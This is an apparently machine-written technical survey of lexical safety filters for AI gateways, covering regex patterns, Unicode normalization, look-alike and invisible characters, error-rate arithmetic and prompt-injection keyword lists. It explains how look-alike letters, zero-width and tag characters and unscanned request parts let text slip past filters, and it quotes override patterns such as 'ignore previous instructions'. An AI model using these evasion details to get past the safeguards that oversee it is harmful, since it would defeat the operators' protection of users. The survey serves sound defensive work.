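# Lexical Safety Filters Across Scripts and Text Formats: What Their Patterns Catch, Miss and Wrongly Flag

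## What lexical safety filters are and how their errors are counted

A lexical safety filter is a program that checks text going into or out of an AI system against a list of strings and patterns. It registers a match if the text contains a listed string or fits a listed pattern, and otherwise lets the text pass. It has no model of meaning. Most of the patterns are regular expressions (regexes), which each describe a set of strings. For example, a one-line regex for "three digits, a hyphen, four digits" covers ten million strings. Operators use these filters to catch personal data and passwords, abusive language, and prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give.

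Lexical filtering is much older than language models, and so is its best-known failure. In April 1996 the profanity filter of the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the town's name contains an obscene word. "Scunthorpe problem" is now the usual name for false positives in which harmless text contains a blocked string of letters. Requiring a space or punctuation mark on both sides of a keyword prevents the Scunthorpe error, but not false positives on whole words that also have an innocent use. *Content filters in Guardrails*, a documentation page from the data-platform company Cloudera, lists "act as" among its example keywords to block, which would also match a sentence about a bank that agrees to act as trustee.

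### Where a filter sits and what follows a match

These filters usually run in a gateway, a server between an application and the company that hosts the model. The text passing through it includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages, the arguments a model writes when it calls a tool, the tool output (text that a program returns to an AI agent, often as JSON, YAML or a table) and the model's answer. Which of these the filter scans is a setting, and the defaults differ a good deal. According to agentgateway's *About guardrails*, the gateway scans the system prompt, messages and tool output of a request, but not tool arguments unless the operator adds them. Kong's prompt guard plugin scans only messages in the user role. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists tool arguments and tool results among the text that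 its filter for personal data does not evaluate. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, scans messages in every role and tool arguments that arrive as a string, but not those that arrive as a JSON object. A filter may therefore miss something because it never scanned the text, even if its patterns would have matched.

When a pattern matches, the filter can record, redact or block. Recording writes a log entry and leaves the text alone. Redaction replaces the matching span with a placeholder and forwards the rest. Blocking rejects the whole request, typically with HTTP error code 403. A false alarm therefore takes up a reviewer's time if the filter records, removes harmless text from a message if it redacts, and turns a user away if it blocks. agentgateway warns of two technical limits on redaction. It cannot rewrite a response that is already streaming to the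 client, so the matching text goes through unmodified and without an error. Masking inside tool arguments can also leave JSON that the provider cannot parse.

Vendors advise operators to record matches before enforcing a filter. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode for studying false positives and negatives before enforcement, and OpenRouter recommends its flag mode for "measuring true-positive rates on your own traffic". Reading a log of matches shows how many of the flagged messages were hostile, but the log omits hostile messages that matched nothing, so estimating misses requires a separate set of known attacks.

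### One message through the pipeline

*ai-prompt-guard*, the manual page for a plugin of the open-source gateway Apache APISIX, gives a harmless example. An operator runs a service that rates whether a purchase was decently priced, and wants every message to contain a dollar amount and no phone number. A user writes that a man named John (647-200-9393) paid $12.5 for a coffee in El Paso. A full filter pipeline has five stages, though few products have all of them.

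1. **Decoding.** The request arrives as JSON, a text format made of named fields. The filter parses it and extracts the user's sentence. Some filters go on to undo other encodings. AWS offers a menu of such steps for its web firewall, among them Base64 (a way of writing any data in 64 plain characters) and HTML escapes, and applies them after it has taken the text out of the JSON.
2. **Normalization.** The filter rewrites the text into a standard form so that variants of a character compare as equal. It may turn capitals into small letters, collapse runs of spaces, or fold Unicode variants together. The lowercase step that AWS documents covers the letters A to Z, which is the whole alphabet for English and not for French or Russian. In the coffee message there is little to change beyond the capitals. OpenRouter normalizes a copy and leaves the text it forwards as it was.
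3. **Matching.** The filter first looks for the required dollar amount and finds it. It then tries the forbidden pattern: three digits in parentheses or three digits and a hyphen, then three more digits, a hyphen and four digits. The number fits.
4. **Scoring.** In APISIX one forbidden match settles the matter. Other systems add up points, as in CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, which describes a widely used rule set for web firewalls: each matching rule adds to a total, and the firewall denies the request when the total reaches a threshold.
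5. **Action.** The gateway rejects the request with the message "Request contains prohibited content". The same sentence without the phone number goes through, and the model replies that $12.5 is expensive for a coffee.

The first pattern in this example is labelled "US dollar amount", but the dollar sign, the commas and the cents are all optional, so any single digit matches it, including the digits of the phone number. The label describes what the pattern is meant to match, but the filter applies only the pattern itself, so a mismatch between the two can go unnoticed until an unusual message arrives.

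### Three kinds of signal, and four ways a text can vary

The patterns in such filters match three kinds of evidence: single characters, keywords and structural markers. Every character has a code point, the number that the Unicode standard assigns to it, and some code points are suspicious by themselves. OpenRouter, for example, reports certain invisible characters even when no forbidden phrase accompanies them. Keywords are words and phrases that the filter matches exactly or almost exactly. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a plain exact-match list, while Cloudera's table sets a separate action and capitalization rule for each keyword. Structural markers are signs of layout or role, such as a list number, an arrow, a code fence, or a line that begins with "System:". They don't indicate a text's topic, since a recipe and a set of dangerous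 instructions can both be numbered lists.

How well a filter works on a new kind of text depends on the text's language, script, encoding and format, which people often confuse. Language is, for example, English, Spanish or Hindi. Script is the writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari. Many languages can share a script, and some languages use more than one. Encoding is how characters are represented as data, for instance directly or as Base64. Format is how the text is arranged, for instance as a sentence, a table, a JSON object, or digits in groups of three or in pairs. A pattern can still work after one of these properties changes but fail when another does, as with the APISIX phone pattern and the keyword "confidential".

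| What changes | Example | US phone-number pattern | Keyword "confidential" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English message translated into Spanish | still matches | no match |
| Script | the same words and numerals written in Devanagari | no match: the pattern lists only the digits 0 to 9 | no match |
| Encoding | the whole text in Base64 | no match until decoded | no match until decoded |
| Format | digits grouped in pairs, words moved into table cells | no match | still matches |

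These are coverage gaps, which are types of input that a filter is meant to catch but that take a form its patterns do not match. The table also shows why "multilingual support" is too vague a description of a filter, since a phone pattern needs no translation and still fails on three of these four rows.

### Why operators keep them

Gateway makers give speed as their first reason for using lexical filters. agentgateway says a regex check takes under 1 millisecond, while a call to an outside moderation service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) also measured its lexical layer at under a millisecond. The pipeline built around that layer handled about 400 queries a second, compared with roughly 13 for Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and fewer than one for NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that called a language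 model for its checks in this test.

Running time and cost follow the same order. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a language model acting as judge took 3.7 to 5.0 seconds and cost $0.0007 to $0.0008 per sample, or about $700 to $800 per million messages. The regex guard in the same comparison took no measurable time, but it caught nothing on three of the four test sets and 8.8% of attacks on the fourth, while the judge caught between 50% and 100%. Neither raised a false alarm.

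Some trained classifiers are as fast as lexical filters, which weakens the argument for using the filters for speed alone. The classifier in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), a compiled support vector machine, averaged 0.32 milliseconds. The paper still calls the regex layer "essential for catching known templates at near-zero cost" but adds that it cannot replace a learned boundary.

Lexical filters are easier to audit than other filters. MuleSoft's *Regex Prompt Guard Policy* returns the names of the patterns that a blocked request matched, and CRS rules typically log the rule's number and the data that triggered it. An engineer who receives a complaint can find the responsible line, change it, and know that the same input will give the same result tomorrow. A local pattern list also does not depend on an outside provider. When an external moderation service is unreachable, agentgateway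 rejects the traffic by default.

A badly written regex can take a very long time to run, even on a short input, if the matching engine backtracks, meaning that it retries every way of dividing up the text. MuleSoft avoids this with an engine whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but that engine does not support some features, such as patterns that depend on neighbouring text. OpenRouter rejects custom patterns that nest one repetition inside another. It also tells its customers that pattern screening is "a filter, not a security boundary", which is consistent with the catch rates above.

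### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Three rates describe a filter's errors. Recall is the share of hostile inputs that the filter flags. The miss rate, which some papers call the bypass rate, is one minus recall. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate inputs that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are hostile.

Recall and FPR each concern one class of message, so they stay the same if hostile messages become rarer while the messages within each class keep their character. Precision does not. If π is the share of hostile messages, R the recall and F the FPR, then

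precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, 1 in 1,000 of them is hostile, and its filter has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,590 | 989,410 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,590 flagged messages, 600 are hostile, so precision is about 5.7%. If the filter blocks flagged messages, it rejects more than sixteen legitimate messages for each attack it stops. Catching all 1,000 attacks at the same FPR would raise precision only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.1% with recall still at 60% would raise it to 37.5%.

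On a test set that is half attacks, the original filter would show a precision of 98.4%. Published evaluations tend to resemble that test set more than live traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of programs that detect compromised agents from their tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then recalculated the results of their own trained detector for a 2% attack rate and got a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Putting the same error rates into the formula at 1 attack in 1,000 gives a precision of about 0.4%. The same arithmetic applies to word lists.

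### What a clean test can establish

Every measured rate comes from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how far the true rate might be from it. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 95% intervals would contain the true rate. For *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) had two people label the same 200 prompts as legitimate or not, and the two disagreed on one. The observed disagreement rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.8%.

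When a test produces no false alarms, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the FPR. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent legitimate messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. A test with no false alarms in 300 messages is therefore still compatible with an FPR of 1%, the rate that produced 9,990 false alarms above. The FPR has to stay below about 0.06% for false alarms not to outnumber the 600 true alarms, and supporting that claim takes about 5,000 legitimate messages without a false alarm.

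The simplest detector that Shire and Kim tested used keywords and regexes, and flagged a prompt on a single match. On the main test set, it flagged none of the 1,848 legitimate prompts and about 72 of the 2,070 attacks, giving a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.035. By the rule of three, its FPR could still be as high as 0.16%. If 1 in 1,000 messages were an attack, it would raise 35 true alarms and up to 1,620 false ones per million messages, so its precision in use could be as low as about 2%.

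The rule also assumes that the test messages resemble the traffic the filter will meet. Shire and Kim ran the same patterns on 1,472 legitimate prompts that discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour, and the patterns flagged 337 of them, or 22.9%. Sampling error cannot explain the rise from zero to 22.9%, which came from the difference in the legitimate text. Abbasi and colleagues saw a milder effect when changing only the share of hard legitimate cases moved their detector's precision between 0.039 and 0.117. An operator who wants to show an FPR below 0.06% in every language and format it serves therefore needs the 5,000 clean messages from each of them, because a rate measured on English chat does not bound the rate for Hindi invoices.

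## Look-alike, invisible and mixed-script characters

A filter that misses a hostile invoice in Hindi may lack the right keywords or layout patterns, but it can also fail at the level of single characters. It matches text by code points, the numbers that identify characters (usually written as U+ and a hexadecimal number), while a reader sees only their shapes. The English word "cop" (U+0063, U+006F, U+0070) and the Russian word "сор", meaning litter (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440), look the same in most fonts, but a pattern for one never matches the other.

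Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, a study of how text-analysis programs count words in online posts, traces the steps between the two views. The computer reads bits, converts them into a code point, looks up the character for that code point, and draws its visible shape, or glyph, from a font. Different code points can look the same on screen for several reasons. Unicode may offer two ways to write one character, as with é, which can be a single code point or a plain e followed by a combining accent. One character may be a styled version of another, such as the extra-wide Latin letters of Japanese typesetting, or an unrelated letter with the same shape, as in the Russian example. The text may also contain an additional character with no visible shape. Each of these cases needs a different remedy, and every remedy has side effects on legitimate text.

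### The four normalization forms

Normalization is the usual remedy for double representations and styled variants. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four normalization forms, based on two kinds of equivalence between sequences that represent the same abstract character. Canonically equivalent sequences should always look alike, as the two versions of é do, while compatibility equivalents may look or behave differently, as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5 do.

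All four forms first split characters into their parts and sort the accents and other combining marks into a fixed order. The forms with a C in their name then recombine the parts wherever a single code point exists for the combination, and those with a D leave them apart. The forms with a K also replace compatibility equivalents.

| Form | é | The ligature ﬁ | Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | one code point | ﬁ | Cyrillic а |
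| NFD | e + accent | ﬁ | Cyrillic а |
| NFKC | one code point | f + i | Cyrillic а |
| NFKD | e + accent | f + i | Cyrillic а |

The last column never changes because Latin a and Cyrillic а are separate letters, so neither kind of equivalence applies to them. Moe and Roald (2026) also note in *Stringalign*, a paper on software for comparing transcriptions, that no normalization form gives confusable characters a common code point. A form that did would leave ordinary Russian words spelled partly in Latin letters.

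NFKC merges many characters within one script. When Di Cristofaro applied it to a file of 8,160 different characters, all Latin or shared between scripts, 5,850 remained. Software can also apply NFKC incompletely. In the same test, SketchEngine, which normalizes its input with NFKC, left at least three styled versions of c and q unchanged.

Normalization does not change ASCII, the 128 basic characters that include the English letters and digits. An English pattern therefore works on normalized text without changes, but a Spanish pattern has to be in the same form as the text. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ, the macOS Finder still decomposes file names, which turns ñ into an n followed by a combining tilde. Unless it normalizes both the keyword and the file name, a filter looking for "contraseña" (password) with ñ as a single character will miss the word in a file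 name copied from a Mac, even though nobody has tried to evade the filter.

Joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one, because a combining mark at the start of the second string may belong to the last letter of the first. A gateway that receives a message in pieces should therefore join them before normalizing. Normalization can also change the length of the text considerably. Under NFKC, one Arabic ligature that stands for a whole phrase becomes 18 code points. Positions in the normalized text then no longer match those in the original, which complicates redaction.

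### The table of confusable characters

For look-alikes from different scripts, the consortium maintains a separate file, confusables.txt. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), specifies how programs should use it. The current version is 18.0.0, from August 27, 2026. Each line of the file maps a character to a prototype, which is one or more characters that represent its shape. Cyrillic с maps to Latin c, and the ligature œ maps to the two letters o and e. A program that compares two strings first reduces each of them to a skeleton:

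1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete the characters that normally have no visible shape.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The standard's example is "scope", which has the same skeleton in Latin letters as in five Cyrillic letters that look the same. If a string contains Hebrew or Arabic letters, the program first puts its characters into display order. Two such strings can look the same in a left-to-right paragraph but different in a right-to-left one.

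Skeletons are suited to checking whether a new short name, such as a user name or web address, resembles an existing one. A lexical filter instead looks for patterns in running text. The Unicode Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". In one of the standard's worked examples, the digit 1 becomes the letter l, so a phone-number pattern would no longer match that digit in a skeleton. An engineer can convert a list of keywords into skeletons and compare them with the skeleton of the text, but can't convert a regex for "three digits and a hyphen" this way.

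The table and NFKC also disagree on some characters. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo compared NFKC with an earlier version of the table, which had about 6,565 mappings. For example, NFKC replaces the long s of old printing, ſ, with its modern equivalent, s, but that version of the table maps it to f, which it resembles. If a filter uses both steps, its result for these characters depends on which it runs first.

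Nobody knows how complete the table is. Its compilers ran programs over large numbers of fonts to find characters with identical glyphs, collected lists from volunteers, and removed pairs that always look different at common sizes. The consortium says that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia still need special attention. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, found Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters underrepresented in that year's table. They trained a neural network to judge visual similarity, and it predicted 8,452 look-alikes that the table did not contain. They inspected only a random sample of these and concluded that some were likely to be correct, so the figure is not a count of confirmed gaps. The network's groupings also overlapped only moderately with the known ones, with an average score of 0.592, where 1 is a perfect match.

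The table also cannot record that two different sequences look the same, because it only maps single code points, each to another code point or to a sequence. The consortium's example is the Tamil word "shri", which has two spellings that common platforms display identically.

The table also produces false matches because it treats resemblance as transitive, so if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, then X and Z count as confusable. For example, the Turkish letters i and ı differ only in the dot. They look the same when an accent replaces the dot, so the table treats them as equivalent everywhere. The consortium accepts such matches because a graded measure of similarity would take much more computation.

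The mappings change between versions, and programs that store skeletons have to recompute them after every update. In May 2026 the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to the file for version 18.0. Filters do not receive these revisions automatically. Many programs rely on ICU, a library for multilingual text, which moved to Unicode 18 only in late October (Unicode Consortium, *ICU 79 Released*, 2026). Two filters with the same settings can therefore treat the same character differently if they use different versions of the data.

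### Script mixing as a signal

Instead of asking what a string resembles, a filter can ask whether its characters belong together. The mixed-script test in Technical Standard 39 assigns each character c a set A(c) of the scripts that use it. Digits, punctuation and other shared characters count as belonging to every script. The test then takes the intersection over the whole string:

R = A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ).

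If R is empty, no single script covers the string, so the string is mixed. The sets also include a few combined writing systems. Japanese, for example, covers kanji, hiragana and katakana, so a normal Japanese word that uses several of them does not count as mixed.

The Unicode Consortium applies the test to several variants of the word "Circle". The table below compares the test's results with those of NFKC and the skeleton method for the same variants.

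| Variant of "Circle" | NFKC restores the plain word | Script test flags it | Skeleton matches the plain word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the six letters Cyrillic | no | yes | yes |
| All six letters Cyrillic | no | no | yes |
| Digit 1 in place of l | no | no | yes |
| Latin C, then mathematical letters | yes | no | yes |

The script test catches only the first variant. It misses the all-Cyrillic word because all its letters are from one script, and it misses the mathematical letters because Unicode counts them as symbols that every script shares. Skeletons catch all four, but they also match the Russian "сор" with "cop". The consortium says a check for words with a look-alike in another script is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings, and it suggests looking at the context. The Cyrillic version of "circle" is unremarkable in a domain name ending in the Cyrillic .рф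 but suspicious in one ending in .com. A chat filter could use the surrounding sentence as context, since an all-Cyrillic word is normal in a Russian sentence and odd in an English one.

Legitimate text also mixes scripts, and how often it is flagged depends first on whether the filter tests whole messages or single words. A Russian message that mentions Windows contains two scripts, so the test would flag the whole message but pass each of its words. Testing word by word still flags some brand names and stylized spellings, such as the consortium's examples Toys-Я-Us, HλLF-LIFE and Teχ. It also flags scientific terms that combine Greek and Latin letters, such as "β-carotene" and "Δt". Normalizing text before the test can add false flags. The micro sign in "µm" (micrometre) has its own code point, which counts as shared between scripts, but NFKC replaces it with the Greek letter mu, so "µm"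 passes the test before normalization and fails it afterwards.

In bilingual writing, whether a mixed-script word passes depends on which scripts it combines. The Chinese word for karaoke, 卡拉OK, combines Chinese characters with Latin letters and passes because the current rules include a combined writing system for traditional Chinese and Latin. The Japanese word for T-shirt, Tシャツ, fails the basic test. The standard defines looser restriction levels for such cases. One allows Latin with Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The next allows Latin with any one other script in common use, except Cyrillic and Greek, which share many letter shapes with Latin. A filter set to that level accepts Latin letters attached to a Hindi or Arabic word but still flags "IT-компания", an everyday Russian word for a technology company, if it treats hyphenated words as one. The remaining false alarms therefore mostly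 affect Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian and Greek writers, and scientists.

The consortium designed these levels for name registration, where an applicant can pick another name or appeal. Someone sending a chat message has no such opportunity, so script mixing works better as one part of a score than as a reason to block. Mixed scripts within a word are weak evidence on their own, but much stronger if the word's skeleton also equals that of a listed keyword, because few legitimate brand names or formulas would meet both conditions.

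### Characters with no visible shape

Many Unicode characters affect how text behaves without being visible themselves. The zero-width space marks where a line may break, and the soft hyphen marks where a word may be split across lines. Joiners and non-joiners control whether neighbouring letters connect. Variation selectors choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a black-and-white or colour heart. Tag characters are invisible copies of ASCII characters. Any of these characters can interrupt a keyword so that an exact pattern no longer matches, and none of the four Unicode normalization forms removes them.

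The skeleton procedure deletes all invisible characters, which is safe when comparing strings but harmful if applied to the text itself. In Persian, the six letters نامهای mean "names of", and the same letters with a zero-width non-joiner before the last two, نامه‌ای, mean "a letter". Malayalam needs a non-joiner to spell "eyewitness" correctly. In Sinhala, the "Sri" of Sri Lanka needs a joiner, and the Unicode Consortium calls the word's appearance without it unacceptable. Thai and Khmer do not put spaces between words, and writers can use the zero-width space to mark word boundaries.

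Emoji depend on the same characters. In Di Cristofaro's example, the emoji for a woman juggling with a medium skin tone consists of a juggler, a skin colour, a joiner, a female sign and a variation selector. A program that deletes the joiner turns this one picture into a juggler and a separate ♀. All three text-analysis programs in the study split at least some joined emoji this way. A filter that flagged every joiner or variation selector would wrongly flag many ordinary messages with emoji.

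The standard has a more selective rule for joiners in names. It permits a non-joiner only between letters that would otherwise connect, or next to a virama (the sign that suppresses a vowel in Indic scripts), and it permits a joiner only after a virama. A filter could use the rule to separate joiners that have an effect from stray ones, and this would slow it only slightly because these characters are rare. The filter would need an exception for emoji. The rule is also too permissive for Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one specific case. Most of the other Tamil sequences it permits look the same with and without the joiner.

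Unicode 18.0, released in September 2026, clarifies which uses of variation selectors conform to the standard. The Unicode Consortium now recommends that software make non-conforming uses visible, because research shows that sequences of invisible variation selectors can be used to attack AI applications. This protects human readers, but a filter still has to recognize such sequences itself.

### How one documented filter combines these steps

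According to OpenRouter's documentation, its injection filter checks messages in every role by default, but an operator can limit it to user messages. If several sets of rules apply to the same request, the filter uses the broadest scope.

OpenRouter lists several parts of a request that reach the model unscanned: files, images, audio, refusals, the model's earlier reasoning, and some content blocks in a provider's own format, such as search results and documents. It says the list is not exhaustive. Retrieved documents are a common place for prompt injection, so the unscanned blocks may matter more than any character the filter fails to fold.

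For the text in scope, the filter runs its patterns on the original and on normalized copies. To make the copies, it applies the following changes:

- It decodes tag characters into the visible letters they correspond to.
- It removes invisible characters and combining marks. A second copy treats the invisible characters as spaces instead, because they can stand inside a word or between two words.
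- It applies NFKC, and reduces characters that become a letter in brackets, such as ⒜, to the letter.
- It strips the accents from accented Latin letters.
- It replaces look-alike letters with Latin ones according to a short table.

The filter then rejoins fragments of a broken word if together they spell a word from its patterns. If a match appears only in a normalized copy of the text, the filter logs it with a separate label next to the pattern's name, so a reviewer can see that it depended on normalization.

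OpenRouter's look-alike table is much narrower than the Unicode Consortium's and covers only letters that look identical to Latin letters, which OpenRouter lists as one of the filter's limitations. A shorter table misses more disguised words but creates fewer accidental matches. OpenRouter's table also does not change digits, so patterns that contain numbers keep working. Russian, Greek and Japanese text does not trigger the Unicode detectors by itself.

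Folding accents causes some false alarms. "Systém" is the ordinary Czech and Slovak word for "system", so a filter that folds accents treats the support-ticket line "Systém: Windows 11" as an imitation of the role label "System:". The English version of the ticket also matches, so folding accents extends an English false positive to two more languages.

Flag emoji required special rules. Most national flags consist of two special letters and contain no tag characters. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales consist of a black flag followed by invisible tag letters, which the filter otherwise treats as hidden text. OpenRouter therefore does not report short tag sequences that have the form of a flag. It removes the three British flags from the normalized copy and decodes the letters of any other such flag in case they contain a phrase. Another copy omits all flags, so that a real flag between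 two words does not interrupt a pattern. Tag characters in any other arrangement count as a detection even if no phrase accompanies them.

### What normalization costs legitimate text

Every step that makes variants equal also makes some different words equal. The table gives one legitimate example for each kind of step, including some steps that OpenRouter does not use.

| Step | Original | After the step |
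|---|---|---|
| Strip accents | Spanish "año" (year) | "ano" (anus) |
| Strip all nonspacing marks | Hindi "कुल" (total) | "कल" (yesterday or tomorrow) |
| Replace look-alike letters | Russian "сор" (litter) | "cop" |
| Replace look-alike digits | Bengali "৪" (4) | "8" |
| Remove invisible characters | Persian "a letter" | "names of" |
| Apply NFKC | 2⁵ (thirty-two) | 25 |

A profanity filter that lists "ano" and matches whole words would flag every Spanish message that contains "año" (year) if accents were removed first. A filter can also miss words if it folds the message but not the list, because a listed word such as "año" then never matches. The Hindi and Bengali examples could both appear on an invoice, where one changes the label of the total and the other doubles an amount. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", and compares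 them to converting everything to capitals, which can help a search but also alters the text. For general text it recommends NFC, which would leave every example in the table intact but would also leave most disguised keywords undetected.

Some styled text is legitimate. Di Cristofaro studied the Instagram posts of 13 fashion brands from 2022 and points out that letter styles help companies and users build an identity online. A filter that treats mathematical or decorative letters as a sign of evasion would flag such posts. A filter that folds the letters into plain ones and then looks for a forbidden phrase would flag a post only if it contains one.

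Most of these problems become smaller if the filter checks a normalized copy and forwards the original. The model then receives "año", the Persian letter and the Bengali 4 as the user wrote them. Normalization harms only the few messages that are wrongly flagged because an altered word happens to match a pattern, instead of every message the filter alters.

Those false matches still add up across copies. If a filter flags a message whenever any copy matches, adding a copy can never lower the filter's FPR. That rate is at least the highest FPR of any single copy, and can be as high as the sum of all the copies' FPRs.

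Matching on a copy also makes redaction less precise. A match in the copy has no exact position in the original, so OpenRouter replaces the whole segment of text instead of only the matched phrase. If the match is in tool arguments that parse as JSON, the filter replaces every string value in the object, including values that did not match. Redaction scans each part of a message separately, while blocking and recording join the parts first, so a phrase that spans two parts can trigger a block but not a redaction.

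Forwarding the original text also weakens security, because hidden characters that match no pattern reach the model unchanged. A gateway that deleted all invisible characters would stop them, but it would also misspell Persian and Sinhala words and split combined emoji. OpenRouter compromises by raising a separate alarm for tag characters, which have hardly any legitimate use outside flag emoji. The same approach would not work for joiners, which many languages need.

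### Normalizing at inference and normalizing training data

OpenRouter describes how its filter works but does not publish its recall or FPR. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, measured the effect of normalization on a related task, the detection of AI-generated text. Their detector is a trained classifier, and the hostile inputs are AI-written texts altered to pass as human. Its preprocessing, which resembles OpenRouter's, uses a table to replace look-alike characters, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, removes every invisible formatting character, and collapses spaces.

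The researchers could normalize the training texts, the texts to be judged (at inference), or both. They trained the detector with each option and submitted the results to the hidden test of the RAID benchmark, which has 672,000 texts. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Judges raw text | Judges normalized text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw text | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Trained on normalized text | 79.48% | 94.52% |

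Normalizing text at inference helped whether or not the training data was normalized. Normalizing the training data hurt performance with or without normalization at inference, so the best combination was to train on raw text and normalize only at inference.

Normalizing the training data did harm because RAID contains each text in several altered versions. Three of the alterations only substitute look-alike characters, insert zero-width spaces or change the spacing. Normalization undoes these exactly, so the altered text becomes identical to the original and deduplication then removes it. As a result, the detector was never trained on the disguises it was supposed to learn. In a sample of 1,892 rows, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%.

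Nearly all of the effect came from two of the twelve kinds of alteration, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. When a detector was trained on normalized text but run on raw text, it found 11.05% of the texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. Normalization at inference then brought both to 96.98%, the same rate as for unaltered texts. Mady and colleagues saw the same pattern in Fast-DetectGPT, which is not trained on labelled examples. This suggests that the benefit of normalizing at inference depends on the kind of alteration, not on their particular model.

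The smaller differences in the table are less certain than the 15-point gap in the bottom row. Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration that differed only in their random starting values spanned 10.68 percentage points. That spread is smaller than the 15-point gap but larger than the 2.8-point gap in the top row. The detectors trained on normalized text also had about 35% fewer RAID rows, so the experiment does not separate the effect of losing disguised examples from the effect of having less data.

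Engineers write a lexical filter's patterns from collected attacks, rather than training it, and measure recall on the same collection. If they normalize and deduplicate the collection before saving it, disguised attacks become copies of plain ones and are removed, so they can no longer test whether the filter recognizes disguises. The collection has to keep the raw text, and the filter has to normalize it again in each test.

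The experiment provides little evidence about how normalization harms legitimate text, because all of its data is in English. On two collections without Unicode alterations, the results with and without normalization at inference agreed to four decimal places, as expected for text that is almost entirely ASCII. The same steps would strip accents from Spanish text and non-joiners from Persian text, and Mady and colleagues leave open whether their method works for other scripts.

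## Keywords across languages and writing systems

Normalization can turn a disguised letter back into a plain one, but a keyword filter still finds only the words on its list, in the forms its developers entered. English words have few forms, spaces separate them, and the basic regex symbols for letters and digits cover the whole alphabet, so it is easy to overlook how much keyword matching depends on the language. Many other languages lack at least one of these advantages.

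### Building a list and searching with it

A keyword list usually begins with collected examples, which its authors then vary. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, describe the process in detail. They wanted to find web pages that contain instructions for AI systems, and built their list in four steps:

1. They collected seed phrases from research papers, industry reports, blog posts and published demonstrations.
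2. They identified recurring structures, such as overriding earlier instructions, assigning the model a new role, or asking for hidden context.
3. For the main parts of each structure, such as the verb or its object, they gathered alternative wordings.
4. They substituted these wordings into the structures and removed duplicates, which left 3,963 phrases.

A structure with three variable parts and five wordings for each gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 phrases, so a few dozen structures are enough for thousands of entries. The list includes only variations in the parts that the authors chose to vary, so it omits commands with the same meaning but a different structure.

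The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages using the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which combines all the phrases into a single tree of characters, where phrases with the same beginning share a branch. Searching every page for each phrase in turn would have taken almost 4.8 trillion searches. The program reads each page once and follows the tree one character at a time. After a mismatch, it continues from the longest ending of the text just read that is also the beginning of a listed phrase. The running time depends on the length of the page and the number of matches, and hardly at all on the length of the list. A keyword list therefore doesn't need to be short for the search to be fast, although every added phrase can bring false matches.

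A regex that allows other text between keywords can replace many exact phrases in a list. One pattern in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* matches "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" in that order, with any text in between. Another matches "forget" followed later by "rules" or "instructions", so it would also match a student's message saying "I always forget the rules for operator precedence".

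### Matches and confirmed injections on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines. A listed phrase can also appear in a tutorial, source code or a news article about prompt injection, so they checked the matches, partly in groups of near-identical cases. They counted a match as confirmed if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system and did not merely quote or explain one.

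| Source | Matches | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43.3% |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 98.8% |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 100% |
| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 49.3% |

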